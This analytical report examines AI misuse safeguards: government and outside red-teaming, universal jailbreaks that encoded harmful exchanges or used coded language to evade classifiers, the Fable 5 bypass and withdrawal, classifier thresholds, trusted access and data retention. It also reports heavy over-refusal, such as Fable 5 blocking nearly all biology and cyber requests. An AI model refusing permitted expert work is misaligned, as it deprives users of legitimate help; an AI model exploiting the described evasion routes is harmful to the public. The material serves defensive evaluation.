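In September 2025 Anthropic reported that government testers from the UK institute and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had found a universal jailbreak that the company had missed. It encoded harmful exchanges so that the classifiers for Opus 4 and 4.1 didn't recognise them. Anthropic restructured its safeguards to address the whole class of attack, because patching one encoding would have left the others usable. The same month, OpenAI reported that the UK institute had sent it more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses in its biological safeguards for ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. Some reports led to engineering fixes and others to new training for its classifiers.

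These rounds of attack and repair improve safeguards, but they support a release only if someone attacks the repaired version. This is why NIST's advice to repeat red-teaming when a developer adds safeguards matters. The UK institute successfully attacked an earlier version of GPT-5.5's safeguards but never got to verify the final one, so its evidence didn't show whether the repair worked. The institute did retest GPT-5.6, and broke its safeguards in every round.

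If testers have broken the safeguards in every round so far, the results give no evidence that they would fail in the next. The developer needs a rule for when to stop testing that doesn't depend on the launch date. The rule could, for example, require that a team of agreed skill find no universal jailbreak within an agreed number of hours in two consecutive rounds. Hours spent testing an earlier version count for less after a major repair, because the repair may have introduced new weaknesses.

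The retest should also cover more than the weakness the developer fixed. Timm and colleagues ran the same expert-built attacks on Grok 4.3 and its successor, Grok 4.5, and found 10 universal jailbreaks for biology on the older model and none on the newer one. In the other four domains, the newer model had as many as the older one, or more, which a retest confined to biology would have missed.

### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

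On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5 to a small group of partners and Fable 5, the version with much stronger safeguards, to the general public. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Fable 5 passes certain risky requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. The public release therefore depended on judging that the classifiers would catch dangerous requests and that Opus 4.8 was safe enough to answer the requests they caught.

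Researchers at Amazon found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. On 12 June, after learning of their report, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and a second Anthropic model. The controls required Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals, but it couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. That month the government also asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, according to *A Federal Framework for Governing Frontier AI* by the American advocacy group ARI.

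Anthropic tested whether other models could reproduce the Amazon findings. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 could all find the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried could write the same exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and much less capable model. If these results are right, the bypass defeated a safeguard but added almost nothing to what an attacker could already do.

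Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also flags harmless coding requests more often. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* describes this single filter as the fix that ended an 18-day standoff. CAISI reviewed the safeguards before the government lifted the export controls on 30 June. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new versions of the safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

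The repair and the retest both took place, whereas the record does not show both for GPT-5.5. But the 99% figure covers only one known technique, so it is weak evidence of how the safeguards would handle the next one. If the old safeguards were already extraordinarily strong, it is also hard to see how the retest changed the overall risk. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the result a "fragile truce", which seems fair because the two sides had not agreed beforehand on which kinds of failure would justify a withdrawal.

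### Grading a jailbreak

In July 2026 Anthropic published a draft scale to fill that gap, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, as Anthropic describes it, runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each step is meant to be several times more serious than the last. Four scores determine the level:

- capability gain, or how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
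- breadth, or how many different offensive tasks it works on
- ease of weaponisation, or how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack
- discoverability, or how easily an attacker could obtain the technique

The total sets the minimum severity level. Assessors may raise it, for instance if no quick repair exists, but may not lower it. For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic promises to begin deploying preliminary measures as soon as it confirms the severity, which is far stricter than a one-month deadline.

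If a jailbreak provides no capability gain, scoring stops and it is rated informational, however broad it is. If Anthropic's tests were right, the Amazon bypass would presumably have received that rating. The US government evidently took it more seriously, at least at first. Part of the disagreement was therefore about whether to count every safeguard failure or only those that give attackers something new.

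Counting only new capabilities makes sense for deciding which repair is most urgent, but the rating then depends on what other models can do. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that found the flaw just before then would have been rated severe but would be rated zero today. As strong open-weight models spread, more failures will drop to zero without any safeguard having improved. The rating also depends heavily on which models the assessor chooses for comparison, and the assessor will often be the developer.

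### The Fable and Mythos system cards

Developers publish system cards with their models to describe the models' tests and safeguards. Anthropic concluded in the card for Fable 5, based on red-teaming by its own staff and outsiders, that breaking the model's cyber safeguards was extremely difficult, though not impossible. The Amazon report appeared within days. It doesn't contradict the card if the bypass was as minor as Anthropic believes, but it does show how little a government can learn from a phrase like "extremely difficult" about which failures to expect.

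Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports no jailbreak of critical severity. This is more informative than the earlier wording because it refers to a published scale, but by itself it does not rule out jailbreaks one level down, which are also serious.

In November Anthropic released Fable 5.2 to all users. Organisations working on cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2 through verification programmes (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The model's capabilities determine which protections Anthropic's policy requires. The company judged that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2, its threshold for novel weapons.

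Some of the evidence came from an exercise in which expert teams used Mythos 5.2 on demanding scientific problems, one on viruses that infect bacteria and another on rare earths. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the main results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the card. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without Mythos 5.2 would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for the earlier Opus 5.5. Of the 16 people working on viruses, 13 said they could not have finished in 16 hours without the model. However, no report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often misjudged which technical details mattered.

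The time saved had nearly doubled, while the plans stayed mostly unworkable. The low feasibility scores could reasonably justify Anthropic's decision, and Mowshowitz agrees with it. But the results he quotes come with no threshold at which Anthropic would have made the opposite decision.

### Whether developers judge themselves too kindly

Mowshowitz complains that such decisions are "a function of vibes". The company gathers a lot of data, finds the new model somewhat more capable than the last, and then decides whether this feels like a new level. He thinks the decisions are good most of the time, but he worries that a series of modest steps could contain one that matters, and he is not convinced that the method would catch it in advance.

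In June, Anthropic called its judgement that Mythos 5 remained below CB-2 "much less clear" than for earlier models. A company that needs a release to pay for its computing has an obvious reason to resolve such doubts in its own favour, and it also chooses the tests, the graders and the wording of the threshold. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* says that developers have usually compared a model's safeguards with those of its predecessor, which shows whether the safeguards improved but not whether they are adequate.

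Developers can answer that nobody has a validated number to use instead. The uplift model's results can vary more than a hundredfold with its inputs, and a company that committed to a wrong threshold might withhold a safe model or release a dangerous one. People who have seen all the evidence could easily judge better. Anthropic can also cite decisions that went against its commercial interest. It activated ASL-3 without proof that the model required it, limited Mythos 5 to a small group of partners, and accepted more false refusals in Fable 5. It has since promised government testers earlier access to its models and their safeguards.

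That record is good evidence that Anthropic doesn't always favour release, but weaker evidence about the hardest cases, because the company still released a product in each of these decisions. It could sell Opus 4 under ASL-3, and the classifiers allowed it to sell Fable 5 to the public on the day it restricted Mythos 5. One company's record also isn't evidence about developers whose models broke for under $300 in FAR.AI's tests.

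A company that lacks a validated threshold has good reason to use judgement, but it should still state its trigger in advance. Before the exercise with expert teams, Anthropic could have written down that a feasibility score of, say, 6 out of 10 would by default count as reaching CB-2. The number would be somewhat arbitrary, and the company could still overrule it, but it would have to explain why it was departing from a rule it had set before seeing the results.

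## What safeguards cost in money, speed and usefulness

Anthropic accepted more false refusals in Fable 5 to lower the risk of misuse. To judge whether such a trade is worthwhile, a developer has to measure how much misuse its safeguards prevent and how they affect the model's expense, speed and usefulness.

| Cost | How a developer can measure it |
|---|---|
| Computing | Extra computing per request, as a percentage of what the model itself uses |
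| Delay | Time to the first word and to the full answer, with safeguards on and off |
| False refusals | Share of legitimate requests that the safeguards block, counted separately for the groups most affected |
| Lost capability | Scores on legitimate tasks, with safeguards on and off |
| Staff time | Hours spent building safeguards, reviewing flags and handling complaints |
| Testing | Pay for red teams and experts, computing for automated attacks, and any delay to the release |

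The cleanest way to measure lost capability is to test one model with two levels of safeguards. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports such a comparison on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents. Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%, and Fable 5.1, the same model with stricter safeguards, scored 55.8%. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks on which earlier, less precise cyber safeguards intervened, according to a footnote quoted in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026). Those safeguards therefore lowered the model's score by about 8%, or 5.1 percentage points, though the newer ones may reduce it less.

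Staff time is harder to price because it comes out of other work. In the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic moved people from other teams to double the number working on its cyber safeguards. An outside bug bounty added more than 1,000 hours of testing, according to SecurityWeek. Preparing safeguards can also hold up a release. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) estimates that waiting for a more precise biology classifier would have delayed general access by weeks or months.

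### Choosing a blocking threshold

A classifier typically gives each request a score, and the developer chooses the score above which to block. Lowering this threshold catches more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones. Take the earlier example of a service with 10 million requests a day, 100 of them harmful, and suppose its classifier has three possible settings:

| Setting | Harmful requests missed per day | Harmless requests blocked per day |
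|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 20 | 1,000 |
| Middle | 5 | 10,000 |
| Strict | 1 | 200,000 |

Moving from the lenient setting to the middle one stops 15 more harmful requests and adds 9,000 false refusals, or 600 for each extra harmful request stopped. Moving from the middle setting to the strict one stops only 4 more and adds 190,000 false refusals, or 47,500 for each. The strict setting is better than the middle one only if missing a harmful request is more than 47,500 times as bad as a false refusal.

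The same reasoning gives a rule for a single request. Let *p* be the chance that the request is harmful, *M* the cost of missing a harmful request, and *F* the cost of a false refusal. Allowing the request costs *p* × *M* on average, and blocking it costs (1 − *p*) × *F*. Blocking is cheaper when:

> p > F ÷ (F + M)

If *F* is $1 and *M* is $9,999, the developer should block any request with more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of being harmful.

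A developer can roughly estimate *F* by asking users or by measuring how much longer their work takes after a refusal. *M* is much harder to estimate. One answer rarely causes harm alone, so *M* is the damage from an attack multiplied by the small increase in its likelihood. In the worked example for the uplift model, each week with the unprotected assistant raised a novice's chance of killing 1,000 people by 0.35 percentage points more than a week without it. At ten requests a week, each answer adds 0.35 expected deaths. If the developer values a life at $10 million, *M* is $3.5 million, and if *F* is $1, the threshold is about 1 in 3.5 million.

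That threshold is so low that even an average request would be close to it. The novices in the example would make about 1,080 harmful requests a year, or roughly 1 in every 3.4 million requests on a service of this size. A question about growing viruses would be far above the threshold. This helps explain why a developer might block nearly all biology at first. But if the damage and the weekly gain could each be half or double the assumed value, the threshold could be anywhere from 1 in 875,000 to 1 in 14 million.

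NIST gives several reasons why developers can't easily narrow such a range. Realistically imitating an attacker may be dangerous or unethical, the few people who understand some threats may be unable to share what they know, and a model's results on one task may not carry over to a similar-looking one.

The rule also needs *p* to be a true probability. A classifier's score isn't one unless the developer has checked it against real traffic, where confirmed cases of serious misuse are very rare. Developers can avoid both problems by choosing a refusal rate first. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of several classifiers so that each would refuse 0.1% of a public collection of chatbot conversations, then measured how many attacks got through. This makes classifiers easy to compare, but it doesn't show how much harm would justify that many refusals.

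### Two-stage classifiers

An accurate classifier is usually a language model itself, so running it on every request is expensive. A two-stage design uses a cheap classifier to check all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a more accurate one. The first stage can have a low threshold for flagging because its flags lead only to a second check.

Suppose the first stage uses 1% as much computing as the model and passes on 5% of traffic. The second uses 25% as much as the model on each request it checks. The total overhead is:

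> 1% + (5% × 25%) = 2.25%

Running the second stage on everything would cost 25%, about 11 times as much.

The saving lowers detection, because the system blocks a request only if both stages flag it. If the first stage catches 98% of harmful requests and the second catches 95% of those it receives, together they catch about 93% (0.98 × 0.95). An attacker needs to fool only one stage, but would have to fool every safeguard if each could block a request alone. The developer should therefore set the first stage to miss as few harmful requests as possible, even if it then passes more harmless ones to the second stage.

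As with other combined safeguards, the 95% must come from a test on requests that the first stage passed to the second. If the second stage was instead tested on all harmful requests, the chain could catch between 93% and 95% of them.

Requiring two flags also reduces false refusals. If the second stage receives 5% of all traffic and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless requests it sees, the system refuses about 0.05% of harmless requests. Both this figure and the overhead are averages. For a laboratory that asks only about viruses, the first stage might send nearly every request to the second, and the overhead would approach 26%.

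### Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++, which Cunningham and colleagues described in January 2026, is a two-stage system meant to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first stage is a probe that reads the internal activity of the protected model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, while it writes. If the probe's score is high enough, the exchange goes to the second stage, a classifier based on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then decides whether to block the exchange using a weighted average of the two scores, with 55% of the weight on the probe and 45% on the classifier.

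The classifier evaluates the answer together with the request. The previous generation's output classifier checked only the answer, so attackers could get past it by having the model write in coded language that looked harmless out of context. Averaging the probe's and the classifier's scores also helps because the two tend to make different mistakes. Their predictions were less correlated than those of two separate classifiers.

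Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems. They counted a bypass as serious if it got more than five of eight test questions answered in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Computing overhead (previous generation = 100) | Refusals on real traffic | Serious bypasses per million red-team attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100 | 0.073% | 18.7 |
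| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038% | 8.9 |
| Two stages, without a probe | 27.8 | 0.036% | 8.8 |
| Final system, with a probe | 3.5 | 0.050% | 5.1 |

Anthropic puts the overhead of the original Constitutional Classifiers, the system in the earlier study, at 23.7% and the new system's at about 1%. For a developer that spends $1 billion a year running a model, the cost of classifiers would fall from $237 million to about $10 million. The paper's headline 40-fold saving is relative to the single classifier, the most expensive of the four systems. The saving relative to the original Constitutional Classifiers is about 29-fold.

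The new system refused 0.05% of a month's traffic from December 2025, compared with 0.38% for the original classifiers. The improvement over the previous generation in the paper's table is smaller, about a third, because that generation refused only 0.073%. Both intermediate systems refused even less than the new one. Some of the refused requests were presumably harmful, so the rate of false refusals is probably somewhat lower than 0.05%.

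Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and made about 198,000 attempts. They found one serious bypass, after 30 hours of work, and no universal jailbreak. If the system were no better than the previous generation, that many attempts would have produced 3.7 serious bypasses on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. The result suggests that the final system protects better, but doesn't firmly establish it, while the saving in computing is clear. Experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks in the two-stage version without a probe, though they needed automated tools and a lot of effort.

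### False refusals for biologists and security professionals

At a refusal rate of 0.05%, most people would rarely see a refusal. Scientists would see more, because Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the external classifiers did.

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models refuse protein-design questions. It used 47 sets of three matched prompts, which asked for the same kind of work on a harmless human protein, a protein from a dangerous pathogen, or one from the most tightly controlled toxins and pathogens. In May 2026, refusal rates across 19 models ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%.

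A low refusal rate isn't necessarily good, since three of the models also failed to refuse a separate set of 15 prompts that every model should have refused. The benchmark therefore scores models with Youden's J, which is 1 for a model that refuses all of the riskiest prompts and none of the harmless ones, and 0 for a model that refuses both equally often. Grok 4.20 had the best score, 0.787, although six models refused more often. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions and was no better at detecting risky prompts.

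However, J is only as reliable as the labels. One of the prompts labeled riskiest asks for a protein that binds tightly to a bacterial toxin, which might be useful as a treatment. A model that helps with it loses points, even though the request may be legitimate medical research.

False refusals matter more when a model runs a series of steps by itself, because a refusal at any step ends the whole process (Weidener et al.). If a workflow has 20 steps and each has an independent 1% chance of a false refusal, about 18% of runs will fail.

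Fable 5 refused far more than that when it launched in June 2026, because Anthropic had deliberately blocked almost all biology questions. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, collects results from outside testers:

- Vals AI, a company that tests models, reported that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of its biology and cybersecurity questions.
- On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.18% when the weaker Opus 4.8 answered whatever the safeguards blocked. When Vals AI counted refusals as failures, the score was 55.56%.
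- On Vals AI's overall index, the same change in scoring lowered the result only from 75.14% to 74.92%.

The safeguards made the model close to useless for some professions unless another model answered instead, even though the overall index showed almost no loss. The GPQA result also shows how much a good fallback model can reduce the harm from a false refusal. Anthropic's apps switch to a weaker model automatically, but developers who build on the model have to set this up themselves.

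Customers may also have to pay for a refusal. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the company charges for some requests that it blocks before the model answers, including those its biology classifiers stop. The charge is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks, and Anthropic says false positives are rarest in the categories where it applies. However, a biologist whose request is wrongly blocked still has to pay for it.

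Security professionals complained too. SC Media quotes Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive research at IBM's X-Force, as saying that Fable 5 rejected "even innocuous tasks like reading a blog post". Matt Suiche, another security veteran, reported that asking it to write secure code triggered the safeguards. These are anecdotes, but they fit the test results and Anthropic's account of how broadly it set the classifiers. Anthropic lists secure coding and debugging among the uses it did not intend to block, but acknowledges that its safety margin could catch them.

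Making safeguards visible can also increase false refusals. Fable 5 launched with hidden safeguards against using it to develop other advanced language models. Anthropic said that visible safeguards have to be more robust because users can probe them, while it could target hidden ones narrowly and cause very few false positives (quoted in Willison, 2026). After a backlash, the company apologised and made them visible. It warned users to expect more false positives while it refined the safeguards (Fortune, 2026).

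Anthropic has since reduced the blocking. An August update cut biology fallbacks by about 85%, and Fable 5.1 brought about 60% fewer cyber interventions per session in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that in early tests Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, with about 60% fewer blocked in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before.

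These percentages don't show how many legitimate requests the safeguards still block. Part of the drop in cyber interventions came from better classifiers, and part came from a decision to let Fable 5.1 look for vulnerabilities in source code. A developer should report the two separately, because the decision changed what the safeguards are meant to block rather than how accurately they block it. Virology, toxicology and drug design remain largely blocked, and Anthropic still doesn't recommend Fable models for professional biology research.

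### Trusted access

Better classifiers can't remove all of these refusals, because a legitimate expert and an attacker may send exactly the same request. Anthropic puts penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a client's systems) and exploit development in a "high-risk dual use" category, where the legitimacy of the work depends on who is doing it and with what permission. A trusted access scheme collects that information. Vetting lowers *p* in the blocking rule. A request for a working exploit might have a 1 in 100 chance of being harmful from an anonymous account and a 1 in 100,000 chance from a verified security firm, so the same threshold could block the first and allow the second. Trusted access can't restore knowledge that a developer filtered out of the training data.

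OpenAI offered three levels of access to GPT-5.5 for security work, as OpenAI describes them:

| Level | Who it is for | Examples of intended work |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Everyone | Reviewing and patching code |
| GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber | Verified defenders working in authorised environments | Analysing malware, confirming vulnerabilities |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Specialists who pass stronger verification and accept tighter account controls | Authorised penetration testing and exploit development |

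Trusted users must still follow OpenAI's usage policies, which the company says prohibit stealing data and deploying malware. OpenAI also committed $10 million in credits to security teams with a record of finding and fixing flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure.

Anthropic runs a Cyber Verification Program and a Life Sciences Verification Program. The second relaxes the biology safeguards for professional research and leaves the others in place. When Mythos 5.1 came out in September 2026, it was available only to a set of US organisations, and Anthropic had enrolled its first life scientists in partnership with the US government. By November, organisations could apply to expanded versions of both programmes, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). A graduate student abroad or an independent security researcher with legitimate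 work may still be unable to join.

A developer can reach more people by offering a product built on a model instead of direct access to it. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* argues that the riskiest behaviour occurs when users have direct access and can steer the model towards harm. Claude Security uses Mythos to scan a customer's code and suggest repairs, and all Claude Enterprise customers can use it without joining the Cyber Verification Program. This seems a good compromise for routine scanning, but is of little use to someone whose job is to write exploits. Testers should check whether a customer can submit someone else's code and use the findings to attack its owner.

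### Testing a trusted access scheme

A developer should test a trusted access scheme by trying to get in. With the developer's permission, but without the reviewers' knowledge, a red team could apply using invented companies, borrowed affiliations or real but irrelevant qualifications. The developer would record how many applications succeed and what each success costs. If the reviewers reject all of 100 false applications, the true success rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3%, by the rule of three. At that rate, someone who could make 50 independent applications would have a 78% chance of getting in at least once.

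This result should be considered together with evasion effort. If breaking the public model's safeguards takes 40 hours and getting a trusted account by fraud takes 15, a well-informed attacker will choose fraud, and improving the public classifiers will add no protection against that attacker. Stealing or renting a trusted account may be even quicker, so testers should also measure how long a developer takes to notice that someone else is using the account.

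Some harmful users will pass any identity check because they are who they claim to be. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* points out that such a user can split a dangerous project into many small tasks that each look harmless. A developer could test for this by giving red-teamers real trusted accounts and asking them to work slowly from permitted research towards a prohibited goal. The developer would measure how much they obtain before the monitoring stops them.

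The developer also needs to know whether trusted access reduces false refusals. It can run the same legitimate tasks through public and trusted accounts and compare how many are refused. It should also record how long applicants wait, how many qualified people it turns away, and how many affected users never apply, perhaps because they don't want to hand over identity documents. If trusted access removes 90% of false refusals for its members but only 10% of affected professionals join, it removes 9% of the false refusals in that profession, assuming everyone makes similar requests.

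## What verification requires developers to see, and user privacy

Red teams and test sets cover only the misuse that somebody thought to include. NIST points out that people can apply a general-purpose model in areas its developer never considered, which makes misuse hard to anticipate. To find out how much misuse gets past its safeguards, a developer has to examine real use, which includes people's medical questions, legal problems and trade secrets.

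### Finding the misses

The service in the earlier example receives 10 million requests a day, and its classifier catches 95 of the 100 harmful ones. If the developer checked a random 10,000 of the unflagged requests each day, it would find a missed harmful request about once every 200 days.

The developer could find more misses by checking the unflagged requests that scored closest to the flagging threshold. Suppose the 100,000 highest-scoring unflagged requests each day contain four of the five daily misses. Checking 10,000 of those a day would find a miss every two or three days, and after a month the developer would have a rough estimate of the miss rate. The estimate would leave out the fifth miss, which may be the most worrying, because a request that an attacker has disguised well gets a low score.

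Testers can check misuse monitoring without reading users' conversations by planting attacks themselves. NIST recommends testing misuse detection systems periodically, including by red-teaming. A red team could send attacks through ordinary-looking accounts and count how many the monitoring catches. This tests the live system, but only against attacks the testers know about.

Appeals give some evidence of how often accounts are banned by mistake. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* lists 11.4 million banned accounts, 398,000 appeals and 42,000 reversals for January to June 2026. Anthropic reversed about 11% of the bans that people appealed. If the same share of all bans were wrong, there would be about 1.2 million mistakes. The real number is probably much lower, since people who know they broke the rules have less reason to appeal, but some innocent people don't appeal either. The total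 also includes bans for reasons other than dangerous misuse, such as using Claude from an unsupported region.

### From one request to many accounts

Each method of detection needs a different amount of data.

| What the system examines | Misuse it can find | What the developer must keep |
|---|---|---|
| One request and its answer | An openly harmful request | Nothing once it has answered |
| A whole conversation | A harmful task split into innocent-looking steps | The conversation while it lasts |
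| An account's history | Repeated attempts to beat the safeguards, long projects, stolen credentials | Text or flags for weeks or months |
| Many accounts | Coordinated groups, banned users who come back | The same, plus something that links the accounts |

Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, in which someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access or what security tools can detect in another. Either question could come from an honest administrator, but together they may suggest an attack.

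Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives another example, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt, hoping one will work. A developer could catch some of these attackers without keeping any text by counting flags per account, which would show that one account had triggered the classifier 300 times in an hour. A count wouldn't help with Houze's example, because neither conversation would necessarily trigger a flag. Detecting that kind of misuse requires reading both conversations, which means someone has to store the first.

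### How long companies keep conversations

Anthropic's rules for Claude are in *How long do you store my data?* for consumers and *How long do you store my organization’s data?* for businesses. OpenAI's are in *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* and its developer documentation. Google has separate rules for users of its consumer app (*Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*), developers (*Additional usage policies*), and Google Cloud customers. In the table below, "API" means the interface through which other companies' software uses a model.

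| Service | Ordinary conversations | Flagged or reviewed conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude for consumers | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Up to 2 years, and the classifier's scores up to 7 |
| Claude API | Up to 30 days | The same as for consumers |
| ChatGPT | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Longer if security or the law requires it |
| OpenAI API | Up to 30 days | Longer if the law requires it or to protect the service or other people |
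| Gemini app | 18 months by default | Up to 3 years if a human reviewer has seen them |
| Gemini API | 55 days | 55 days |
| Google's ordinary models on Google Cloud | No routine logging for abuse | Up to 90 days |

If a human reviewer has seen a Gemini chat, Google keeps it for up to three years, even if the user deletes it. Turning off the setting that saves a user's activity cuts storage to 72 hours, but Google may still use human reviewers for safety.

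Anthropic can keep scores for up to seven years, which is useful for verification. A score with no text attached reveals little about a person's life, but a series of high scores over three years could show that someone keeps returning to the same dangerous subject. A toxicologist's innocent conversations could also receive high scores that stay on record for seven years, and after two years nobody could reread the conversations to see that they were innocent.

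The rules on who may read conversations also vary. Anthropic says that no employee can read stored conversations with its most capable models by default. A small group of approved reviewers can see them through a controlled process, for example after an automated flag, and a tamper-proof log records every access. Google lets authorised employees assess flagged content from the Gemini API. On Google Cloud, Google may log and read flagged prompts from customers who accepted the standard online terms, but customers with a negotiated master agreement are exempt by default.

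### Zero data retention

Under zero data retention, a developer doesn't store a business customer's prompts or the model's answers once the model has responded. Banks, law firms and hospitals often want this because they have duties of confidentiality.

Zero data retention has exceptions. Anthropic's *API and data retention* says the company may still keep flagged conversations for up to two years. OpenAI keeps images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse so that staff can review and report them.

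Anthropic stopped offering zero data retention for its strongest models when it released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. It required 30 days of data storage on every platform, including other companies' clouds. According to Axios, Anthropic admitted that this would be unpopular and could pose "real risks to our business success", especially if competitors didn't follow. On 19 August, OpenAI promised to keep offering zero data retention and to add a system called Private Safety Processing (*Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models*, 2026). About two weeks later, Anthropic backed away from its requirement after businesses objected, as Willing (2026) reported in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*.

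Both companies now plan to let customers hold the stored conversations themselves while the developer's software looks for patterns. They differ in who acts on a flag:

- Under Private Safety Processing, the customer gets the full alert and OpenAI gets only its category and severity. OpenAI can use that signal to decide whether to take action, and the customer can choose to share the conversation if it wants to appeal.
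- Under Anthropic's version, described in Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, flags go to the customer, whose own staff investigate. Customers can choose to have no human review by Anthropic at all.

OpenAI also offers to store the conversations, encrypted with keys only the customer holds. It reserves the right to end zero retention for a particular customer, with written notice, and to let staff read flagged conversations if reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks.

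Anthropic is rolling out its system in phases. Meanwhile, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero retention for internal applications, though Anthropic may withdraw this option if they misuse it.

### Which safeguards stop working

Refusal training, classifiers that judge requests as they arrive, and bans based on those classifiers' flags all work without storing users' conversations. Other safeguards depend on how much of those conversations the developer keeps.

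| Arrangement | What the developer loses |
|---|---|
| Developer stores everything for 30 days | Sight of anything older, unless the system flagged it |
| Customer stores it, developer's software scans it | Its own staff's ability to check whether a flag is right |
| Zero retention with no scanning of past use | Detection across conversations and accounts, and any later search for misses |

Even under the first arrangement, a 30-day window covers only about a tenth of the 40 weeks that the most persistent attackers spend on a project in the uplift model's worked example.

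Removing human review makes errors harder to correct. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, warns that it may detect abuse less accurately without human review. A developer that sees only a label such as "cyber, high severity" can't tell a penetration tester from a criminal hacker, so it must trust either the classifier or the customer.

Leaving review to the customer is reasonable when the threat is an employee misusing the account or someone stealing its credentials, because a customer such as a bank wants to stop both. It is a poor safeguard when the customer is itself the attacker, as with a front company. Developers should therefore limit customer-only review to organisations they have vetted. Keeping each customer's data in a separate store may also make it harder to spot an attacker who spreads a project over several customers' stolen accounts.

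Technology can reduce how much customers need to trust a developer. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, OpenAI engineer Tetali argues that encryption and remote attestation can support strong safeguards without routine human access. Remote attestation lets a customer check which software a distant computer is running before sending it any data. A bank, for example, could confirm that the developer is running the scanner they agreed on. Tetali lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the remaining challenges. Updates are difficult because a developer may need to change its scanner within hours of discovering a new jailbreak, while a cautious customer will want to inspect the new version first.

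A developer could compare the three arrangements by planting the same attacks under each and measuring how many it catches and how quickly. If it catches nearly as many with customer-held storage as with 30-day retention, there is little security reason for the developer to hold the data.

### Learning more while reading less

NIST suggests tiered detection, in which cheap automated scanning comes first and people check what it finds. The earlier classifier raises 95 true flags and about 10,000 false ones a day. Suppose a second, more careful model reviews them, and keeps 90% of the true flags and 2% of the false ones:

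> 95 × 0.9 + 10,000 × 0.02 ≈ 85 + 200 = 285

People would read 285 conversations a day instead of 10,095. At five minutes each, that would take three reviewers instead of 105. About 30% of the conversations they read would be real misuse, up from less than 1%.

As in a two-stage classifier, the extra check discards some real misuse, here nine or ten true flags a day. Staff could look for these errors by reading a random 1% of the discarded conversations. They would read about 98 more conversations a day and find a wrongly discarded one roughly every 11 days. A developer can also keep blocking every request the first classifier flags and use the second model only to decide which conversations people read. This would not reduce immediate protection, but the users behind the discarded flags would escape investigation.

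Even this system exposes 200 innocent conversations to a stranger every day, or 73,000 a year. Automated review means people read fewer conversations, but software still processes every message, and users may object to that too.

Grouped summaries let a developer see how people use a model overall without identifying individual users. Clio, which Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic described in 2024, has a model summarise each conversation while leaving out identifying details. It then groups similar summaries, drops groups that are too small, and has a model check the group descriptions for private information before an analyst sees them. In a test on artificial conversations with known topics, Clio recovered the right topics 94% of the time, compared with 5% for random guessing.

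This accuracy is good enough for a developer to notice that many people have started asking about a particular kind of fraud, even one that no test set covered. It is much less useful for estimating rare misuse. If 6% of conversations end up in the wrong group, those errors could easily outnumber the real cases of a harm that occurs once in 100,000 requests. The minimum group size protects privacy but also hides a lone attacker. A model does the privacy check, and it can miss a detail that would identify someone to a colleague or neighbour.

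### Identity checks

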